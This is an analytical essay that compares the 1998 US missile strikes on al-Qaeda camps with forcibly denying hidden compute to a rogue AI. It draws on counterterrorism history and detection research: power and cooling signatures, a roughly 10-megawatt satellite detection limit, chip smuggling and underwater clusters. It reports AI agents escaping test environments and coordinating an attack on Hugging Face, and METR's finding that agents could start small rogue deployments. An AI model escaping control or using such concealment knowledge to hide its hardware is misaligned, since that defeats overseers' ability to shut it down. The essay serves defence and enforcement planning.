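# Terrorist camps and hidden compute as targets of forcible denial

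## What is forcible denial, and what are the two kinds of target?

Forcible denial is the use of military or police force to stop an adversary from using a place or resource that it needs. The United States used it against al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's militant network, on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after bombs struck two American embassies in East Africa. The US Navy fired cruise missiles at a group of training camps near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. The camps contained little to hit, and Outlook India's *Ten Missiles And Only My Hen Was Killed* reports that the missiles badly damaged about six mud and stone buildings at the main target, the Arab camp.

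Some writers on AI risk expect that governments may one day want to disable a very different sort of site, a building full of AI chips running an AI system that nobody controls, in a country that will not or cannot switch it off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, estimates that a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would fit on about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, and would draw about 10 megawatts.

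No published study appears to fully compare terrorist camps and hidden compute. The facts about camps come from the history of counterterrorism, and those about chips come from a young literature on verifying AI agreements and on losing control of AI. Most of the connections between the two are inferences.

### Sanctuary and the host government

The problem is hard mainly because the targets are in territory that someone else governs. A sanctuary is territory where a group can operate because the authorities there will not or cannot stop it. The host government is the one whose territory contains the camp or the hardware, whether or not it knows or consents. In Afghanistan the host was the Taliban, which then ruled most of the country and had allied itself with bin Laden. Nobody can say in advance who the host of a runaway AI would be. It might be a government that hopes to keep the system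 for its own use, or one that does not know the hardware is in a warehouse in its territory.

Police carry out forcible denial on a small scale when they break into a data center whose owner has refused to shut it down. Voluntary shutdowns, export controls and negotiated inspections fall outside the term, although they may serve the same end.

### Three levels of force

The lowest level is a single strike on whatever the attacker knows about that day. The standard case is the missile attack of August 1998, which also shows how easily two aims can be confused. *Staff Statement 6*, a paper by the staff of the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, records that a principal objective was to kill bin Laden. The missiles also damaged camps, but killing a person who may be at a site for a few hours is a different task from making the site useless. A strike on a data center would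 be ambiguous in the same way, since it could aim to destroy the only copy of an AI or merely to deprive it of some hardware.

In a repeated campaign, the attacker strikes again as the adversary rebuilds or as new targets are found. Weeks after the Khost strike, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, drafted a plan for such a campaign, called Delenda, from the Latin for "to destroy". It proposed occasional small strikes, whenever the information about a target was good enough. Clarke accepted that individual targets might have little value, because the aim was to wear down the whole network. The United States did not carry out the plan.

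At the highest level, the attacker or an allied force seizes the territory and stays, so that the adversary cannot return. American forces and their Afghan allies did this from October 2001, when they drove the Taliban from power. For compute, the equivalent might range from police occupying one building to an invasion of the country around it. Seizure would also let whoever holds the building examine what was running there, an advantage over bombing that matters more for compute than for camps.

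Each level places different demands on the attacker. A strike requires good information on one day, and a campaign requires it for months or years. An occupation can work with poorer information because soldiers there can search, but it requires a government willing to keep them in place.

### What a camp does and what compute does

American officials said the Khost camps turned recruits into fighters. A man who survived the missiles told reporters that he had gone there only to study the Koran, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘All of Us Were Innocent,’ Says Survivor of U.S. Attack on Camp*. Milt Bearden, a former CIA officer, knew the site from the 1980s, when the agency was helping Afghan guerrillas fight the Soviet army. He told CBS News that knocking down buildings mattered little because bin Laden's real infrastructure was "his bank account and his ability to convince people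 to follow him".

Even on the official account, fighters who finish training at a camp leave and no longer need it. Bombing the camp afterwards may slow the supply of new fighters, but it does not stop those already trained.

Compute is the hardware on which an AI trains or runs, mainly specialised AI chips. To train a model, large numbers of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting its weights until it performs well. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Once finished, they are a file that anyone with access can copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a single consumer drive.

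Running the model is separate from training it. Chips load a copy of the weights and use it to answer questions, write software or operate other machines. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, and many copies can run at once in different places.

Hidden compute differs from a terrorist camp because a trained model still needs chips to run, while a trained fighter no longer needs the camp. This suggests that destroying the building where an AI was trained would achieve little if copies of its weights were already running elsewhere, but that taking away all the hardware available to it would stop it completely. To do that, an attacker would have to find every copy that could still run and every stored file that someone, or the AI itself, could load later.

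Chips differ in speed, so writers on the subject count compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip, which draws roughly one kilowatt with its supporting equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. They cite data sheets for the same Nvidia system as Koopmanschap and Barten do, so the difference is probably due to rounding. Scher and Thiergart also report that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. At that rate, chips two years newer would do the same work on about 40 per cent of the power.

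As a rule of thumb, one H100-equivalent draws one kilowatt. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 of them draw about as much power as a mid-sized commercial building and fit inside a 12-metre container. A thousand draw one megawatt, and a site with 100,000 draws 100 megawatts or more.

### Three kinds of compute target

The Afghan camps were much alike to an attacker, but sites with AI chips differ because the hardware can take three quite different forms. A single answer to whether force can deny compute would therefore be misleading.

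An open data center is one whose location and owner are publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding about three million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. Perhaps only a few of the rest are secret, since Epoch looked only for large sites and could trace 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them. A rogue AI could end up in an open data center because it started there, or because it or a human accomplice rented the capacity. The attacker would know exactly where to aim, and the difficulty would lie with the owner and the host government.

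A hidden cluster is a group of AI chips at one site whose existence or purpose someone conceals. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the chips with no traced owner could still be traced, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, if one exists.

Concealment depends on the site's signature, meaning anything detectable from outside, such as heat, cooling equipment or power draw. Exotic hiding places are probably not the most likely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large cluster on the seabed is technically feasible, but that the hands-on maintenance big training runs now require would be extremely difficult there. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building would be easiest, since equipment can arrive there in ordinary shipments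 and staff can come and go without drawing attention.

Dispersed hardware consists of many small sets of chips in different places, rented, bought or hijacked, that together run copies of an AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 of a similar threat, a botnet, or network of AI agents linked by malware, that could do billions of dollars in damage. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the warning for the Associated Press. The count of 20.2 million chips is too low for this case because it covers only frontier AI chips, and a hijacker might also make some use of the graphics cards and ordinary processors in homes and offices.

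One AI could take all three forms at once, with most of its copies in a rented hall and a few on hijacked machines abroad. Destroying the hall would then remove most of its capacity, but the AI would keep running on the hijacked machines.

### Why the question might arise

The vocabulary comes largely from RAND, an American research institute that has long advised the US government. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as a system responsible for such an event. The system does not have to be conscious or hate anyone to meet this definition. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, so it covers nuisances as well as catastrophes.

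Vermeer considers only the catastrophic case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, and looks for countermeasures with worldwide reach. In a footnote, Vermeer sets aside physical strikes on power and computing infrastructure because a first look suggested they would be hard to scale worldwide. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, but says they are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Forcible denial mostly concerns the cases Vermeer leaves out, in which an AI occupies a limited number of sites, some of them abroad.

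*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants in four RAND exercises reacted to the extreme version. The exercises began in spring 2025 and had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, now spreading through computer systems worldwide. Participants wanted to isolate data centers that might be compromised, whoever turned out to be responsible. Beyond that, their response depended on who was behind the attack. They favored confronting China if it was responsible, but working with China quickly to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible against agents that had spread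 so widely. The exercises are evidence of what officials would try to do in such a crisis, but not that the crisis is likely, since the designers wrote it into the script.

As of early December 2026, no AI is publicly known to have run on its own hardware outside human control. Agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but in October Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. The evaluation group METR studied four leading AI companies and concluded that AI agents there could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down (*Progress Report*, 2026).

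The second finding is reassuring only if somebody investigates. In the best-known incident of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments worked together through a message board, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. METR was also judging companies that have strong reason to find a rogue deployment on their own machines, and a host government may not. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

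Some researchers object to the word "rogue." Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, says the agents did what their training had taught them to do and the security around them was extremely lax. He may well be right about the cause, but for forcible denial the cause matters less than whether the people in charge of the hardware can and will turn the system off. In the incidents so far, they were able to turn it off.

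### Six points of comparison

How far the Afghan experience applies to compute depends on how the two kinds of target compare on six points:

- visibility, or whether an outsider can tell from its signature that a site is there;
- identification, or how sure the attacker can be of what is inside, since a satellite may show a large cooling plant without showing what the chips are doing;
- mobility, or whether the people in the camp, or the AI on the chips, can leave before the strike arrives;
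- dependence on people, which covers everyone the target needs in order to keep working, from instructors and cooks to technicians and electricity suppliers;
- speed of replacement, or how soon the adversary can have an equivalent site in use after losing one;
- value to the host government, or what that government would lose by giving the target up.

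## Why did striking the Afghan camps achieve so little before 2001?

Before 11 September 2001, the United States knew where many of the camps were and had missiles that could reach them. It fired on them once, in August 1998. Officials debated another strike for the next three years but never launched one. Their reasons for holding back had as much to do with the nature of the camps as with the weapons available.

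### The camps and what came out of them

Most of the camps were flimsy. William Cohen, President Clinton's defense secretary, remembered them as primitive and easy to build, with "rope ladders". General Hugh Shelton, then the country's most senior military officer, spoke of "jungle gym" camps. Both remarks appear in the 9/11 Commission's *The Military* (Staff Statement 6). Other Pentagon officials called the camps inexpensive and rudimentary, although none seems to have estimated what one cost. The training could still be dangerous, and one of bin Laden's operatives lost a leg in an explosives accident at a camp. Intelligence reports also linked one camp, Derunta, to chemical weapons work.

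Tarnak Farms was more solid, with about 80 buildings of concrete or mud brick inside a ten-foot wall. It stood in the desert on the edge of Kandahar airport and was bin Laden's main home in 1997 and 1998. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, CIA officers mapped the whole site and worked out which houses belonged to his wives and where he was most likely to sleep.

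The officers then planned a night raid in which Afghan tribesmen would enter the compound and abduct bin Laden. They rehearsed it four times between autumn 1997 and May 1998. The lead officer in the field put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40 per cent, while headquarters told the attorney general 30 per cent. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later said that he alone had called off the raid, on the recommendation of his senior operations officers. The CIA's managers doubted that the tribesmen could do it, and officers in the field heard that cabinet officials feared civilian deaths. The CIA had a complete plan of the buildings more than three years before September 2001, but officials still had to judge whether an attack was worth the risk.

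The camps mattered because of the people who passed through them. The 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* (2004) cites an American intelligence estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps supported by bin Laden between 1996 and September 2001, or very roughly 2,000 to 4,000 a year. No more than a few hundred seem to have joined al-Qaeda itself, which used the training to select recruits. Other militant groups used the wider network of camps and guesthouses to prepare fighters for wars in Kashmir, Chechnya and Tajikistan.

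Some trainees went on to plan attacks largely on their own. Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian living in Canada, trained in Afghanistan in 1998, the year of the missile strike. He left in early 1999 with $12,000, a notebook of bomb-making instructions and chemicals hidden in toiletry bottles. That December, US customs inspectors caught him with explosives in his car, on his way to attack Los Angeles airport.

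The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004) describes his case and that of a cell in Jordan that had obtained a terrorist manual on CD-ROM. The manual was evidently not enough for the Jordanian plotters, who arranged in June 1999 for four men to get more explosives training in Afghanistan. Anyone could copy the instructions, but learning to use them safely still seems to have required an instructor and somewhere to practise. Both cases also suggest that training continued after the missile strikes.

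### The strike of August 1998

The military had begun planning such a strike before the embassy bombings. In June 1998, after Tenet called off the raid on Tarnak Farms, Shelton asked General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, for military options. Zinni's staff proposed firing Tomahawk cruise missiles at eight camps, including Tarnak Farms.

On 8 August, the day after the bombings, Tenet told Clinton's senior advisers that terrorist leaders were about to meet near Khost. He expected several hundred people to attend, including bin Laden. The CIA described the area as effectively a military encampment, away from towns and villages. The advisers quickly agreed to attack the meeting and kill bin Laden and his chief lieutenants. White House staff recommended firing even without firm evidence that the leaders were there, and Cohen also wanted to show that the United States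 would not tolerate attacks on Americans.

Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Day Two of the Eighth Public Hearing* that the United States fired 60 missiles. Most hit their intended targets. Tenet's review concluded that they killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. By those figures, the United States used two to three missiles for each person it killed.

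Berger called the dead al-Qaeda lieutenants, but the 9/11 Commission found that the strike killed no terrorist leader. A White House official noted that October that Pakistan's military intelligence service had been training Kashmiri militants at one of the camps, and that Pakistanis had died there. A stray missile also killed several people in a Pakistani village, and Clinton had to apologise to Pakistan's prime minister. American missiles hit a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on the same day, and the weak evidence against the plant made officials warier of later targets.

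The strike came close to killing bin Laden, but at the camps it destroyed only some cheap buildings and killed a tiny fraction of the people who trained there. It also made him harder to target again, because he began to change his sleeping place unpredictably and took on more bodyguards.

### The argument over a second strike

On the day of the strike, Shelton ordered planning for further strikes, and Clinton at first seemed inclined to act soon. A week later Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, advised Cohen that the available targets were not promising. He worried that hitting a few of them would not amount to a strategy. By October the urgency to strike again had passed.

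Clarke's Delenda plan called for repeated small strikes, along with diplomacy, covert action and measures against al-Qaeda's finances. The president's advisers never formally adopted the plan, but they let Clarke pursue everything in it except the bombing. In *Testimony Before the 9/11 Commission*, Clarke (2004) said the United States should have blown up the camps again each time al-Qaeda rebuilt them, as it was then doing with Iraq's air defenses.

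Clarke thought low-value targets were still worth hitting. He told Berger that the United States would never again have a meeting of terrorist leaders in its sights and should not wait for one. He thought repeated attacks might persuade the Taliban to hand bin Laden over and, even if they did not, would show that the August 1998 strikes had not been a single act of retaliation. In June 1999 he and Berger gave Clinton another reason to consider striking first, since al-Qaeda might empty the camps before the United States could retaliate for the group's next attack.

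Cohen and Shelton did not think such simple camps were worth very expensive missiles. Berger worried more about how a failed strike would look. He testified that the advisers had discussed bombing the camps intermittently, for two weeks and for 17 days. They concluded that killing some trainees but missing bin Laden and his top lieutenants would glorify him and make the United States look weak. Clinton shared this worry, which an editorial in *The Economist* had raised by suggesting that the August strikes might have created 10,000 new fanatics.

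Others objected to the wider effects of strikes. The United States bombed Iraq in December 1998 and Serbia from March 1999, and both campaigns drew criticism around the world. James Steinberg, Berger's deputy, argued that strikes on Afghanistan would bring little benefit and cause much resentment of the United States, which already seemed too fond of bombing. Zinni expected more missile strikes to have little military effect, and feared that they would kill civilians and unsettle the region. He preferred to help Afghanistan's neighbours, such as Uzbekistan, build up their counterterrorism forces, but found little money or interest in Washington.

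The objection about cost is weaker than it first appears, because the price of a missile should be weighed against the harm that trained fighters might do, not only against the price of the rope ladders it destroys. If repeated strikes had halved the number of people trained each year, they might have been worth the money. Nobody on either side seems to have estimated how much strikes would reduce training, so neither Cohen nor Clarke could show that he was right.

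The price of Tomahawks cannot fully explain why the camps were left alone, because cheaper weapons were available. In December 1999 Ahmed Shah Massoud, leader of the Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban, offered to attack the Derunta camp with rockets. CIA officers worried that approving the attack might violate the American ban on assassination, and the agency told him not to go ahead without explicit permission.

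Better evidence supports Berger's concern about bin Laden's stature. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, killing 17 sailors, it made a propaganda video that re-enacted the attack and showed the group's camps. According to the 9/11 Commission, the video led many extremists to travel to Afghanistan for training. In February 2001 a source reported that a man who was probably bin Laden often complained that the United States had not yet struck back, apparently because he wanted it to attack.

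The same source said that bin Laden would launch something bigger if no attack came, so restraint was also risky. Paul Wolfowitz, who became deputy defense secretary in 2001, thought the 1998 strike had shown al-Qaeda that it had nothing to fear from American retaliation. That could support stronger action as easily as doing nothing. Berger thought a strike on the camps failed if it missed the leaders, while Clarke thought it succeeded if it interrupted the training. Clarke's standard was probably better for judging a campaign against camps, but it would have been hard to explain to a public that had just seen 60 missiles miss bin Laden.

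US officials repeatedly considered striking the camps. Clinton's advisers discussed attacking al-Qaeda's infrastructure on 24 June 1999 and rejected it, partly because they expected an attack to have little effect and possibly be counterproductive. Clarke proposed striking the camps in the last week of 1999, and again after the *Cole* attack. In January 2001 he sent the Delenda plan to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser. President George W. Bush later told the Commission that he had worried an ineffective air strike would give bin Laden a propaganda advantage, and had concluded that the job required ground forces.

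A bombing campaign begun in 2001 probably would not have prevented the September attacks. Clarke accepted that adopting his proposals that January would not have prevented them. Two of the hijackers had flown to Los Angeles a year earlier, where no strike on Afghanistan could have reached them. Bob Kerrey, a member of the Commission, thought that following Clarke's earlier advice would have reduced the risk substantially, although he believed the Delenda plan would have required a declaration of war. Clarke's and Kerrey's views are compatible, since a campaign in 1998 might have disrupted training before the plot was far advanced, though this cannot be tested.

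### The lack of a middle course

Missiles remained the usual proposal because the alternatives were much harder to carry out. After December 1998, Pentagon planners looked at the AC-130, a gunship that could hit a target more precisely than a salvo of cruise missiles. It could fly only a little over 2,000 miles without refuelling, so it and its supporting rescue aircraft needed bases in the region. Berger said that without Pakistan's help, commandos would have had to start from 900 miles away, with no backup on the ground. Commanders also wanted to know where bin Laden would be when the troops arrived, but reports of his whereabouts were usually out of date by the time they reached Washington.

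Diplomacy against an earlier host, Sudan, had damaged al-Qaeda more than any missile had. Bin Laden lived in Sudan from 1991, but pressure from neighbouring countries and UN sanctions made its government less willing to shelter him. He left in May 1996, and the government reportedly seized everything he owned there. The 9/11 Commission found that the loss of this base was a large part of the reason al-Qaeda carried out no major operation of its own until 1998.

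The Taliban did not yield to similar pressure. Their leader, Mullah Omar, promised a Saudi envoy in the summer of 1998 that he would expel bin Laden, then refused in September. UN sanctions in 1999 and 2000 did not change his mind. Without the Taliban's cooperation, the United States could not ask local police to arrest the trainers and close the camps.

An invasion would not have required the Taliban's consent, but officials told the 9/11 Commission that it had been almost unthinkable before September 2001. They expected little help from Pakistan and no support from the American public. Wolfowitz thought Congress would never have agreed to send even 10,000 troops. The attacks made an invasion acceptable when the existence of the camps had not.

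### What the invasion changed

The camps depended on the Taliban government's support, which the missile strikes of 1998 left in place. Al-Qaeda's members could enter and leave Afghanistan without visas, buy weapons and vehicles, use Defense Ministry number plates and carry money on the state airline. Almost anyone who wanted to train in the camps seemed able to come. The invasion that began in October 2001 removed the Taliban government.

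With the Taliban gone, al-Qaeda could no longer count on those freedoms, and troops could return to any site that anyone tried to reuse. This is probably why the invasion closed the camps as a training system when the missile strike had not. The invasion made it hard to run any camp openly, which mattered more than destroying existing buildings.

Closing the camps did not destroy al-Qaeda. Clarke (2004), in *Testimony of Richard A. Clarke*, argued that the United States had sent forces into Afghanistan too slowly to catch the group's leaders and had used too few troops to stabilise the country. Al-Qaeda became a network of branches that could operate independently. By his count, more major attacks were linked to it in the 30 months after September 2001 than in the 30 months before.

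That count shows that an organisation can survive the loss of its main sanctuary when enough of its people are elsewhere. Closing the camps may still have prevented some attacks, since nobody knows how many there would have been if the camps had stayed open. Clarke blamed much of the growing hostility to the United States on its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Candidate lessons

The Afghan experience suggests five lessons that might apply to hidden compute:

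- The buildings at a target may be worth less than the weapons used to destroy them.
- The value of a target may lie in its people, who can carry on elsewhere if they survive.
- Information about a target may go stale before the missiles arrive.
- A host government that refuses to cooperate closes off gentler means, such as arrests and expulsion.
- Only holding the ground may keep a site closed.

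## How visible is each target from outside?

The Afghan camps were easy to see. American planners had good pictures of them, and the CIA had a complete plan of Tarnak Farms. Bin Laden was much harder to find, and the planners had poor information about him.

The visibility of a compute site depends mostly on its size. A data center that draws 100 megawatts is very hard to miss in a satellite photograph, while a container holding a hundred chips looks like any other air-conditioned structure. Between those sizes, the chance of finding a site depends on how hard someone looks and whether the owner tries to hide it.

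### What gives a data center away

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds large AI data centers, lists three features that together set them apart from warehouses and factories. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof to remove it. A row of backup generators, usually diesel, stands beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid.

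The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing is done inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove about 210 megawatts of heat. A permit for the building gave almost the same figure. The estimate can be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

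Some large sites have no visible cooling plant. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known AI data center by the power its computing equipment draws, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI notes that it is cooled with outside air and has no external cooling equipment. Epoch still found it, and a site that big has many other noticeable features. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

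Steady power draw is another sign of hidden compute. AI chips work day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less electricity after closing time. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. Outsiders can see the pattern only if the electricity company keeps suitable records and shares them.

Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building whose rooftop cooling units were all installed but uniformly cold, which showed that the building was not yet in use. Satellites can take similar pictures. SatVu (2025), a thermal imaging company, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Both firms have an interest in promoting the technique, and both knew where to point the camera. The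 Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so heat alone would not have identified it as an AI site.

Construction is often easier to spot than operation. A large data center takes months or years to build, and free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Epoch's researchers learned from a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, which kept their search short. They looked for freshly cleared land in the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

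Finally, large sites leave paper trails. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Applications may also give the address, the owner and the building plans. Epoch warns that permit publication varies widely between local governments and countries. A government that wanted to protect a site would presumably not publish its permits.

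### Four sizes of site

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signatures fade as a site shrinks. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 100 megawatts or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, says that sites above this size are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and because many are publicly reported. Few other buildings use that much electricity. The main look-alikes are other large data centers, heavy industry and the biggest cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

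A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant. This equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. It looks odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres, because cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

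The power draw is less distinctive at this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, though that count is probably too low. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and university campuses can also draw that much continuously, as can many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

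A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or one megawatt, doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. About 3 per cent of America's millions of commercial buildings have central chillers, which is a very large number of buildings. Somewhere between 1,300 and 30,000 data centers worldwide draw this much power, as do other kinds of buildings.

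At 100 H100-equivalents, or 100 kilowatts, the whole site is a single container. Its outdoor cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, and it uses about as much electricity as many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such a site has no distinctive external signature. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures would still show an ordinary exterior.

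A site this small could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but it could run one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights would fit on about 13 of them, and a hundred chips could hold seven copies. A rogue AI could therefore keep running without a visible site, but it would need many small sites or a few large ones to work on a large scale.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt limit?

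Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Their evidence comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four missed sites are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. The economics of cooling towers give some independent support for a limit of 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.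 They do not report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal in a wide search.

Other researchers worry about clusters of the size missing from the sample. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a country that splits a forbidden training run among many clusters of 5,000 H100 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster, and they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding buildings.

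The limit is measured in power, so the amount of compute below it rises as chips become more efficient. The efficiency of large sites seems to be improving more slowly than the 1.6 times a year that Scher and Thiergart report for chips. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, compared with about 0.8 for H100 systems. One kilowatt per H100-equivalent is still a fair rule of thumb, though it will gradually become an overestimate.

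All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect sites at the upper end of that range to be hard to conceal. They call this judgement highly uncertain because researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

### An extreme case under water

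The most detailed study of a hidden site, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examines how an outsider might detect 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, an unlikely location. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares.

Its heat would warm the water above it. The rise in temperature is roughly the heat released per second divided by the heat capacity of the water that flows past in that time. For 150 megawatts in nearly still water, the study calculates a rise of about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm surface layer mixes less with the water below. A satellite might detect that, but in most open coastal water, currents would carry the heat away, leaving a change smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Clouds also often block the view, and the satellites that measure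 sea temperature most accurately produce coarse images.

Sound travels better than heat under water. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. The study estimates that a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to hear it, which would usually put the buoy inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, oil platforms, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm what was there.

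Satellite cameras and radar cannot see a working pod 30 metres underwater. They are much more useful while the cluster is being built. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a large cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pods. Repair visits would give further chances to detect the cluster, but if the cable was laid before monitoring began, there would be little else to detect.

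On land, the mines and industrial buildings that the study describes as likelier hiding places might be easier to detect once the compute inside them was running.

### Following the chips

Tracking chips avoids the problem of look-alike buildings, at least at the start. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, and buyers pay tens of thousands of dollars for each chip.

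Epoch could not link 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten give as chips are probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates one million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's newer chips as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster could contain far fewer physical chips than its capacity in H100-equivalents.

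The untraced million is also a very rough number. It is the difference between two estimates, and most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range that spans a factor of two. In April 2026 Epoch discovered that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" group, which inflated the group by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire untraced amount.

The total is also out of date, since it appears to describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the untraced share stayed at 5 per cent, 2.5 million of those would be untraced.

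Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten put the coverage of Epoch AI's catalogue of sites at 15 per cent, but the catalogue has since grown. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 per cent of deployed AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to a significant amount of compute. Satellites may be able to detect a 10-megawatt site, but no public catalogue comes close to listing all sites of that size.

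Customs records can narrow the search to a country. They suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smuggled chips are harder to follow. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for several hundred chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. C4ADS examined only six months of government records and says its total is almost certainly too low, but the gap shows how much smuggling trade records can miss.

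### Why the number of candidates matters

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when it searches a very large number of buildings. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a detector catches 90 per cent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other buildings. Suppose also that exactly one hidden cluster is among the candidates, and that each further test is just as accurate and uses independent evidence, such as power records after satellite images.

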